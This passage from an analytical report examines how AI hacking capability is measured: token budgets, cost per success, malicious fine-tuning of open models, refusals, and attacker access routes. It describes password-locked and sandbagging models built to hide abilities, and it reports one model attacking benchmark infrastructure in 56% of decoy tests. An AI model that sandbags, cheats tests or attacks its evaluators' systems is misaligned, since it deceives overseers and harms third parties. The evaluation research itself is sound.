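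A curve can also be flat because of the rule for ending attempts. To save money, the researchers ended an attempt when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models got no feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of attempts ended this way instead of running out of tokens, so a larger token budget couldn't have helped them. A change that made the agent try a different approach, as the self-revising agents in the previous section did, might have raised scores.

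### Longer tasks take more tokens

Larger budgets raise scores partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, using 78 of its own puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR. The number of tokens was proportional to the human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens if the exponent is 0.7, and ten times as many if it is 1.0.

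AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is a steeper rise than the fitted law predicts, under which an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved within the token limit, which may make the longest tasks seem to need fewer tokens than they do.

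A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This may explain why scores rise smoothly with the logarithm of the budget. If the number of tokens tasks require is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget provides enough tokens for a similar number of additional tasks.

An agent that spends more tokens because a task is longer can still cost a constant fraction of what a person would. If it spends more and more on a task of the same length, the extra tokens give it more chances to get something right, and each additional point of score costs more than the last.

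Newer models gain more from a large budget, mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two attempts. On AISI's puzzles, they estimate that the share of average-difficulty tasks within reach was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model, released in April 2026, than for the oldest, from April 2025. The newest model also used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on tasks it could solve, and about 40% as many on the 27 puzzles within reach of every model. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

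### One long attempt or several short ones

An attacker with 100 million tokens can use them all in one attempt, which AISI calls serial, or divide them among ten attempts of 10 million each, which it calls parallel. On The Last Ones, the ten short attempts would almost certainly all fail, since no model has finished it with less than 30 million tokens. On a short puzzle, the ten attempts might do better, because a fresh start can escape an early mistake that a long attempt keeps building on.

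On their five benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues compared giving one attempt the whole budget with splitting it equally among ten attempts, scored by pass@10. This table shows the results at each benchmark's full token limit, and the total budget at which the ten short attempts began to do better.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Short attempts do better from |
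|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

Several short attempts do much better than one long attempt on questions that a model can answer without tools. On the other three benchmarks, the agent must work through a problem step by step, and splitting the budget too early leaves every attempt unfinished. Newer models gained less from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

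The reported HealthBench gain is probably overstated. The researchers counted an answer as a success if a language model graded it above 0.38, and this grader was often wrong by more than 0.2 in either direction. A best-of-ten score favors the answers that the grader happened to overrate, so the errors don't cancel out as the researchers argue, though they would in an average. CTFs avoid this problem because their check is exact.

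*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares continuing one session with starting fresh attempts, using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The best of ten independent attempts will beat another single attempt ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Using ten times as many tokens on fresh attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points. Across four agent systems and four benchmarks, agents kept improving as a single session grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though eventually more slowly. Once a tenfold increase in a session's tokens adds less than 400 points, starting again is the better use of tokens.

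McFadyen and colleagues didn't test splitting the budget across attempts on hacking tasks. TerminalBench may be the closest comparison, since its agents also work through a command line on a live machine. If hacking puzzles behave similarly, splitting a small budget would hurt and splitting a large one would help a little. The best split also depends on the target, which may not allow ten attempts.

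An agent can also make better use of a long attempt if it is told whether its answers are right. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task both with feedback, where the model was told whether its answer was correct and stopped once it was, and without feedback, where it was told only that its answer had been saved. Being able to submit more than one answer raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 and 16.0 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks models eventually solved.

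Feedback did help models improve in fewer submissions on TerminalBench, where they made 90% of their gain within 5 submissions when they were told whether they were right, but took up to 14 without that feedback.

The larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam overstates what most users would get, because they can't readily check whether an answer is right, as hackers usually can. In all of AISI's hacking runs, the model learned whether it had succeeded, so the data don't show how much of the gain depends on that feedback.

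### What a success costs

An attack with a low success rate can still be cheap, so Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. On a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success.

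The model had a higher success rate on the second challenge, but each success cost more. The cost per success depends heavily on when testers stop a failing run. Successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, while many failed ones ran to the limit of 1,000 turns. If Irregular had stopped every attempt at $15 without losing any successes, the cost per success would have been at most about $360.

AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at many budgets. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at very large ones because testers pay to continue attempts that have already gone wrong. It is lowest somewhere in between, and both AISI's and Irregular's data on difficult tasks showed this pattern.

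AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% to 30% shows where the dip might lie, assuming that every attempt spends its whole budget and that tokens cost $0.20 per million. That price follows from AISI's $10 average if every attempt used all 50 million tokens.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7.40 |
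| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11.40 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33.30 |
| 100 million | 35% | $20.00 | $56.50 |

The cost per success is lowest at a budget of around 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. AISI recommends using this low point to estimate capability without overspending, but in this example it would give a score of 8% for a model that can reach at least 30%. Testers can use this budget to estimate what an attack might cost a criminal who has many targets to choose from, but it is a poor guide to the hardest task the model can do.

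The average also doesn't show that some tasks can never be solved on a small budget. If a task needs 30 million tokens, any number of 3-million-token attempts will fail, so the cost per success at that budget is infinite. An attacker who wants that target has to pay for a 30-million-token attempt.

Irregular lists other limits. Prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and a skilled attacker may pay less per attempt than the testers did. Cost also matters less to a state agency that would face serious consequences if the target noticed a failed attempt. When no attempt succeeds, the calculation gives no figure, so Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit on the model's ability than one testers abandoned after $2.

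## Fine-tuning, and abilities a model does not show

More or longer attempts get more out of a model without changing it. Fine-tuning changes the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. It can raise a hacking score by teaching the model a new skill or by bringing out one it already had but didn't show when asked.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count an ability as the model's own if some reasonable prompt brings it out. For example, asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. They admit that this definition fits people who can only send prompts. It leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, which matter as soon as someone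 has a copy of the model.

The amount of training needed is a clue to whether fine-tuning released an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. One or two examples can't teach much, so a large jump after them suggests that the ability was already there. A gain that grows with the number of examples and doesn't carry over to other tasks looks more like new skill. The difference matters to developers because the original test was wrong about the model if the ability was already there. If the ability is new, the test may have been right about the model but still missed what an attacker could turn it into.

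Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it freely, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less freedom because the company trains the new version on the examples they upload, then hosts it. The company chooses the training method and can inspect the data and monitor how customers use the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

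Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

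The researchers made a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. To train hacking skills, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks were 264 CTF puzzles, mostly at high-school and college level. The model had a terminal with security tools and a web browser, and they blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept professional-level puzzles and five cyber ranges for the final test.

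They compared the result with just one other model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3's hacking ability to be well below "High", the level in its risk policy at which a model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm.

The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the trained model still scored below o3. On the five ranges, four rated easy, every model scored zero without hints. The puzzle scores are better evidence than the range scores that training added little, since a model can improve a lot on a range and still fail to finish it.

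Wallace and colleagues found that the original model never refused on their hacking tests, so training it not to refuse could not raise its scores. The browser didn't help either, because 74% of the time the trained model didn't try to use it, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on this kind of work, so a few hundred puzzles made little difference.

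In biology, by contrast, the released model scored zero on one test of long written answers because it refused, but after training it scored above the human expert baseline. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving browser use, neither of which helped in hacking.

The team also tried training on successful runs by a stronger model, and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four points. Finally, they estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once, using

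pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the formula for independent attempts with an added exponent, α, that reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are as likely to succeed as ten independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

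The estimate could be off in either direction. The formula assumes every puzzle can be solved with enough attempts, so it overstates what an attacker can do if some cannot be solved. It also assumes the agent learns nothing from its failures, so it may understate what an attacker can do with an agent that learns from them. Such agents have beaten plain repetition in most tests.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in hacking even with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack" (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The result contributed to the decision to release the model.

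I find the conclusion reasonable for the models of that time, but "worst case" is too strong a name for the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used a simple scaffold, and they cite Incalmo, which took Claude Sonnet 4 from 3 networks to 37, as evidence that more elaborate ones can help. A real attacker could combine a scaffold like that with the extra training. They also warned that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

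### Larger gains in smaller models

Fine-tuning has raised scores much more for models with less earlier training in hacking. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained smaller Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs by two larger open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder. This table shows the share of puzzles that the 32-billion-parameter version solved, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

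| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B, untrained | Qwen3-32B, trained | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 4.7% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Cybench (professional) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| All three | 22.0% | 31.9% | 30.3% |

The student narrowly beat one of its own teachers overall, though not on the professional puzzles. One reason may be that the teachers produced the training runs with help from published notes on how people had solved some of the puzzles. The researchers removed those notes before training.

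The score rose almost in a straight line as Zhuo and colleagues added examples, which suggests that the model was learning new skill and not just revealing skill it already had. An earlier project, Cyber-Zero, trained the same model on 9,464 runs and reached 33.4%. It used 19 times as many examples to score 1.5 points higher, although its runs were synthetic and nobody had checked them against working puzzles.

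Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) got a bigger improvement on a narrower task. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, they trained a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters to turn an ordinary user account on a Linux computer into full control of the machine. They tested it ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with up to 20 rounds of commands per run. Without this training, the model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Training on successful runs by a stronger model raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%.

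The training cost about $121. A Qwen3 model more than three times the size scored only 51.7% without that training. In earlier work on the same scenarios, a professional penetration tester given about five minutes for each solved roughly 75%.

Normann and colleagues kept the test's passwords, file locations and other details out of the training data, so the model hadn't simply memorized the answers. But 10 of the 12 scenarios involved types of weakness it had practiced on, and it solved those every time. The $121 of training helped very little with another type, which the researchers had deliberately left out. The model solved that scenario in 2 of 10 runs, while Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model with no special training, solved it every time.

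Some of the gain was also in speed. With five rounds, the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%, but Opus solved every run when it had 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 52.5% at 20 rounds to 92.5% at 60. Under a tight round limit, training a model to check likely weaknesses first will look like a large gain in ability.

The untrained model's score also depended heavily on the prompt. In a second set of runs, it scored 42.1% with a detailed prompt and 21.7% with a minimal one, while the trained model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. Testing the untrained model with only the minimal prompt would have made the apparent gain from training about 20 points larger. Fine-tuning studies rarely put as much effort into prompting the untrained model as into training the new one, so better prompting could produce part of the gain they report.

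Larger open models have also improved. In *Feyospace-v1*, a seven-person team (Li et al., 2026) reports average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTF puzzles over three starting models.

These results can be reconciled with OpenAI's because the small Qwen models had plenty left to learn, while gpt-oss had already been through much of the training that an attacker would want to give it. More developers now do that training themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning in which the model has to trigger a specific flaw in a real program. As this becomes normal, outsiders may gain less from fine-tuning, because the released model will already have the skill.

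### When a low score is a refusal

The models that OpenAI compared in 2025 rarely refused hacking tests, and the ordinary version of o3 refused 0.7% of the time. By mid-2026, refusals could determine almost all of a model's score on an outside test. *Beyond Success Rate*, the study of what security agents cost to run, includes results for models that refused most Cybench tasks.

The researchers gave each model three attempts at each of 39 challenges, 117 in total, and counted refusals as failures. The solved counts below are calculated from their published success rates.

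| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed without refusing | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol either refused or solved the challenge on every attempt, so its 9.4% score is the share of attempts it did not refuse. Claude Fable 5 declined every attempt before running a single command, so its score of zero gives no information about its hacking ability. Ranking these models by score would put the two most restricted ones last, far below a cheap open model.

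Excluding refusals would also be a mistake, because it would give Sol a perfect score based on only 11 successes. Those are the equivalent of fewer than four challenges, which may have been the ones that looked most harmless. The only good solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse, which developers can do and most outsiders can't.

Refusals depended on the kind of work. On 31 defensive questions about a simulated break-in, each asked three times, Sol never refused and got 97.8% right. Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 runs. How often a model refuses defensive tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse in a hacking test.

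Some refusals are harder to spot because an automatic check can't distinguish them from ordinary failures. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, includes Cybench results for gpt-oss-120b and describes what it calls soft refusals, in which the model gave general advice on how to approach a puzzle but never took the steps itself. OpenAI had found that gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's own hacking tests. The difference in tests may explain the discrepancy, but OpenAI may also have counted only open refusals.

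Testers also cannot rely on the model to report its own refusals. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, found that the model was right 76.7% of the time when it judged 600 of its own responses, and that it missed half of the refusals. A small separate detector was right 96.5% of the time. The model also declined 81% of aggressively worded hacking requests and 13% of harmless ones, so a tester's wording can affect the score even for a model like this one.

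### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers can see when a model refuses a task. But a model might also attempt the task, do it badly and give no sign that it could have done better. Testers can't easily check whether their methods would catch this, because nobody knows the true ability of a real model. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password and compared the resulting score with the score the models got with it.

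The researchers tested these password-locked models on programming, math, explaining mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a model can learn very little from a one-letter answer. Training on one type of problem often unlocked the others, including some locked with a different password.

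Fine-tuning did not raise performance to the hidden level when the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, no matter how many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for hacking and weapons knowledge, which relied on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

If nobody can supply good examples, testers can still use reinforcement learning, provided they can recognize a correct answer. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code mistakes. It did much worse in math, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never produced a correct answer, which left the training little to reinforce. Reinforcement learning suits hacking tasks because they have automatic checks, but testers would face the same problem with a model that never succeeded.

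The locks may have been unusually easy to open. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) tested models whose hidden abilities were locked more securely. Good prompts were enough to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the models that were hardest to unlock. Hacking is closer to code generation because an agent has to write working commands, so a tester who tries only better prompts could miss a hidden ability.

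### Sandbagging

Password-locked models are stand-ins for models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose. A developer can train a model to hide what it can do, or a model can sandbag on its own. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which models underperformed in controlled settings without being told to. That shows current training methods can produce sandbagging, but not whether it lowers released models' scores in real hacking tests.

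The most relevant experiment is a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team tried to identify those two (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

Both sandbaggers started as Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, and imitated a much smaller Llama model when hiding their ability. Cedar did this on most tests, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking puzzles of InterCode-CTF. Oak's "password" was the layout of the text that described its tools. It did badly when the text had the usual four-space indent and well when the indent was two spaces.

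The second team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and analyzing the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one safe to release. The team was 95% confident that one of the honest models was sandbagging, but that model was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

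The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct solution to a task revealed abilities that Cedar had not shown, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try this training on the hacking puzzles, so it missed Oak. After the contest, the researchers found that training on a single example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

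The password had raised the score by only 13 points, so more than 20 of the 35 points weren't part of what Oak had learned to hide. One example had either taught the model something about these puzzles or brought out ability that the password didn't. Honest models also sometimes improved by about 10 points on other tests. A jump after fine-tuning therefore proves that an attacker could get more from the model, but not that the model was sandbagging.

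Other kinds of training worked less well. Practice on a science question made Cedar better at hacking, but practice on other tasks didn't help Oak. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise either sandbagger's scores and lowered most of them. Earlier studies had found that this training could work, perhaps because their training requests were closer to the tasks in the test. A developer who has trained away a model's refusals therefore can't assume that the model is doing its best.

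Taylor and colleagues want better ways to detect sandbagging, but for now they recommend that developers train a model on examples of the task before measuring it. This is good advice for hacking tests, where a working solution is easy to verify, and it addresses innocent and deliberate underperformance. But the sandbaggers in the contest may have been easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for holding back. Such a model could perform well in training and still underperform elsewhere, or fail so consistently that reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward.

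Refusals have clearly lowered published hacking scores, in one case to zero, but researchers have measured sandbagging on hacking puzzles only where they induced it themselves. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't hide sandbagging reliably without special training, but they say they can't give strong assurances.

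## How much of the measured gain reaches real attackers

The researchers who measured these gains could modify and run models with almost no restrictions. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss, and AISI let agents use 50 million tokens without having its account closed. Some attackers have the same freedom and others have very little, depending mostly on how they got the model.

### Four routes to a model

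The formula for the elicitation gap holds the model fixed, but attackers choose their model too. The best result that attacker a can get is

best result for a = the highest S(M, P) over every model M that a can reach and every protocol P that a can use with M

The protocols an attacker can use depend on the model. An attacker may be able to use a weaker model in any way, but a leading model only in the ways its developer allows.

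| Route | What the attacker can change | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Account on a public service | Prompt, scaffold, number and length of attempts | Refusals, filters, monitoring, loss of the account |
| Resold access | The same | Refusals and filters, and a seller who may disappear |
| Open weights | Everything, including refusals and weights | A weaker model, and the cost of running it |
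| Stolen weights | Everything, on a leading model | Carrying out the theft, and the cost of running the model |

An attacker with a public account can already use most of the methods that raised scores in Naptime, Incalmo and AISI's long runs. The main obstacle is the developer's protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes refusal training, classifiers that monitor for abuse while the model works, and later efforts to find and disrupt abusers. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

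A refusal can count against the user's account, which makes the service one of the targets that track earlier attempts. Suppose every forbidden request had an 8.5% chance of getting through, as Astra's figure implies. If refusals had no consequences, a persistent user would eventually get an answer. If half of all refusals led to a closed account, the earlier formula for lockouts gives a 16% chance of ever getting one. The one-half figure is invented, and some requests probably fail every time, but a refusal rate means little unless we know how many tries a user gets. An attack also needs many answers, and many of the requests may look harmless enough that the model never refuses them.

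Resold access weakens the account checks in particular. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on attackers who use "illegal API resellers", who resell access to a model's programming interface. The developer's filters still screen the requests, but the developer sees the reseller's account, not the buyer's. If that account closes, the buyer can look for another seller. Buyers also have to trust that the seller is supplying the model they paid for.

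Attackers who run open-weight models avoid all of these controls, but their models are somewhat less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

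Open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more runs won't get an attacker past a step the model can't do.

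AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly. The underestimate may be larger for an attacker willing to fine-tune, given how much the small Qwen models gained from training. The lag of four to seven months was also measured with few safeguards in place, whereas a criminal has to choose between an unrestricted open model and a restricted closed one. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most Cybench attempts, so the open DeepSeek v4 Flash was more useful to an outsider.

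A thief who copied a leading model's weights would have the best model and full control of it, but would need enough hardware to run such a large model. The EU Code expects developers to guard against this kind of theft by a well-funded professional team. The NCSC's account of recent attacks mentions cheap open models and resold access but no stolen weights.

Scaffolds and written instructions like SelfOp's spread easily between attackers, because thousands of people can reuse one person's work with whatever model they have. A leading model's own ability spreads much more slowly, because attackers who haven't stolen the model must use it under the developer's rules or wait for an open model to catch up.

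### Tests with the safeguards off

Official testers usually measure something close to what someone who stole the model would have. AISI has described turning off the developer's hacking classifiers as common practice in tests of leading models, since the aim is to find the most a model can do. Similarly, the Astra results in *Path to Astra* come from the version that approved security workers get through the Daybreak Blue program, not the default version.

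A score measured without the public version's protections overstates what that version will do for an ordinary account holder, who runs into refusals that the tester never met. It may also understate what the underlying model can do, because the tester used only one scaffold and one budget. Only a test of the public version with its protections on can show how much they reduce performance, and only for the prompts the testers tried.

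### Zero Energy

AISI's 1 December 2026 results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, are a good case for examining what a striking score means for each kind of attacker. The range imitates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

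| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and are well below its typical time and cost. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about the model's success rate on this network, since a streak that long would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were under 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs attacked the same one.

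The models also formed theories about possible weaknesses, tested them and built their own tools, a way of working AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level of its risk policy. A model can reach that level if, given only a general goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. The rating describes what a model can do with the right access, so the public version won't necessarily do this for a subscriber.

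AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards off, and says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on risky security work and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Of the four kinds of attacker, only a thief could count on getting the version AISI tested.

The network also had no staff watching for intruders, only automated security controls. As a rough estimate, the run times suggest that a security team that noticed and expelled the intruder within five hours would have stopped every run, and one that took 15.4 hours would have stopped about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, but that helps only organizations that monitor their networks.

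*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) provides some evidence on live defense by putting AI defenders into ranges alongside AI attackers. In one comparison, each of two defending models kept the attackers from capturing any of the hidden strings. But the defenders had a 30-minute head start, and real security teams rarely get that much warning of an attack. The study also predates the Astra models.

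AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore shows very little about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The mistake matters less for attackers who get inside by other means, such as a stolen laptop or a bribed employee. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

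The lack of internet access may also have held the models back, since they couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The small network, which had no cloud systems or real users, could have helped or hindered the models, because it offered fewer ways in but also left them less to search.

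KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's view that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. This assessment is reasonable because the models did extremely well in the test, but under conditions that helped them.

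The NCSC also expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027. Adding the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured to November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, gives a range from March to June 2027. This estimate assumes that the lag stays the same. When AISI measured it, AISI warned that open models hadn't yet had to match the sudden jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have made another jump since then.

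### Scores that flatter a model

Safeguards and missing defenders affect who can use an ability, while other problems, such as contamination, affect whether the score reflects that ability. A test is contaminated when the model's training data included its answers or something close to them. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze.

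Contamination probably explains part of the 61-point difference, but the new set may also be harder, since it contains only high-severity flaws in a more recent version of the engine. The 39% figure is also imprecise because the set has only 20 flaws, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the gap. During the test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, so it could do more than repeat what it had read.

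Which score is closer to what an attacker would get depends on how up to date the target is. Contamination makes a score misleading about new flaws, but a model that remembers old flaws can still exploit them in unpatched software, which is common on company servers. Chrome updates itself, so the 39% is more relevant for a browser.

Planted flaws cause a different kind of error, because they guarantee that there is something to find. Suppose an agent finds a planted flaw half the time, and only one real target in ten has a flaw within its reach. It would then succeed against 5% of real targets, and each success would take ten times as many attempts as the test suggested. There would also be no way to tell from a failure whether the agent had missed a flaw or the target had none. Planted flaws can also have easier solutions than the designers intended, as they did in CyberSecEval 2.

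In a test, the agent also learns whether it has succeeded. A real intruder usually knows whether a break-in worked, but may not know whether the stolen files are the valuable ones, whether the machine is a decoy or whether anyone has noticed. These uncertainties matter most in long attacks, where the agent has to decide what to do next from partial results.

Models can also cheat. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, agents running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym compromised another organization's systems. OpenAI later built decoy versions of its hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. A score obtained this way overstates a model's skill at the assigned task, although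 attacking the test's infrastructure also takes hacking skill.

### Real software with no planted flaws

FrontierCyber, a test from Irregular, avoids most of these problems. It gives a model a goal that testers can check, such as running code on a particular product. The products are current software and hardware in the form anyone could buy or download, with no planted flaws or prepared route to the goal. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and on two more conventional ones.

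| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multistage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single-skill tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single-skill tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single-skill tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

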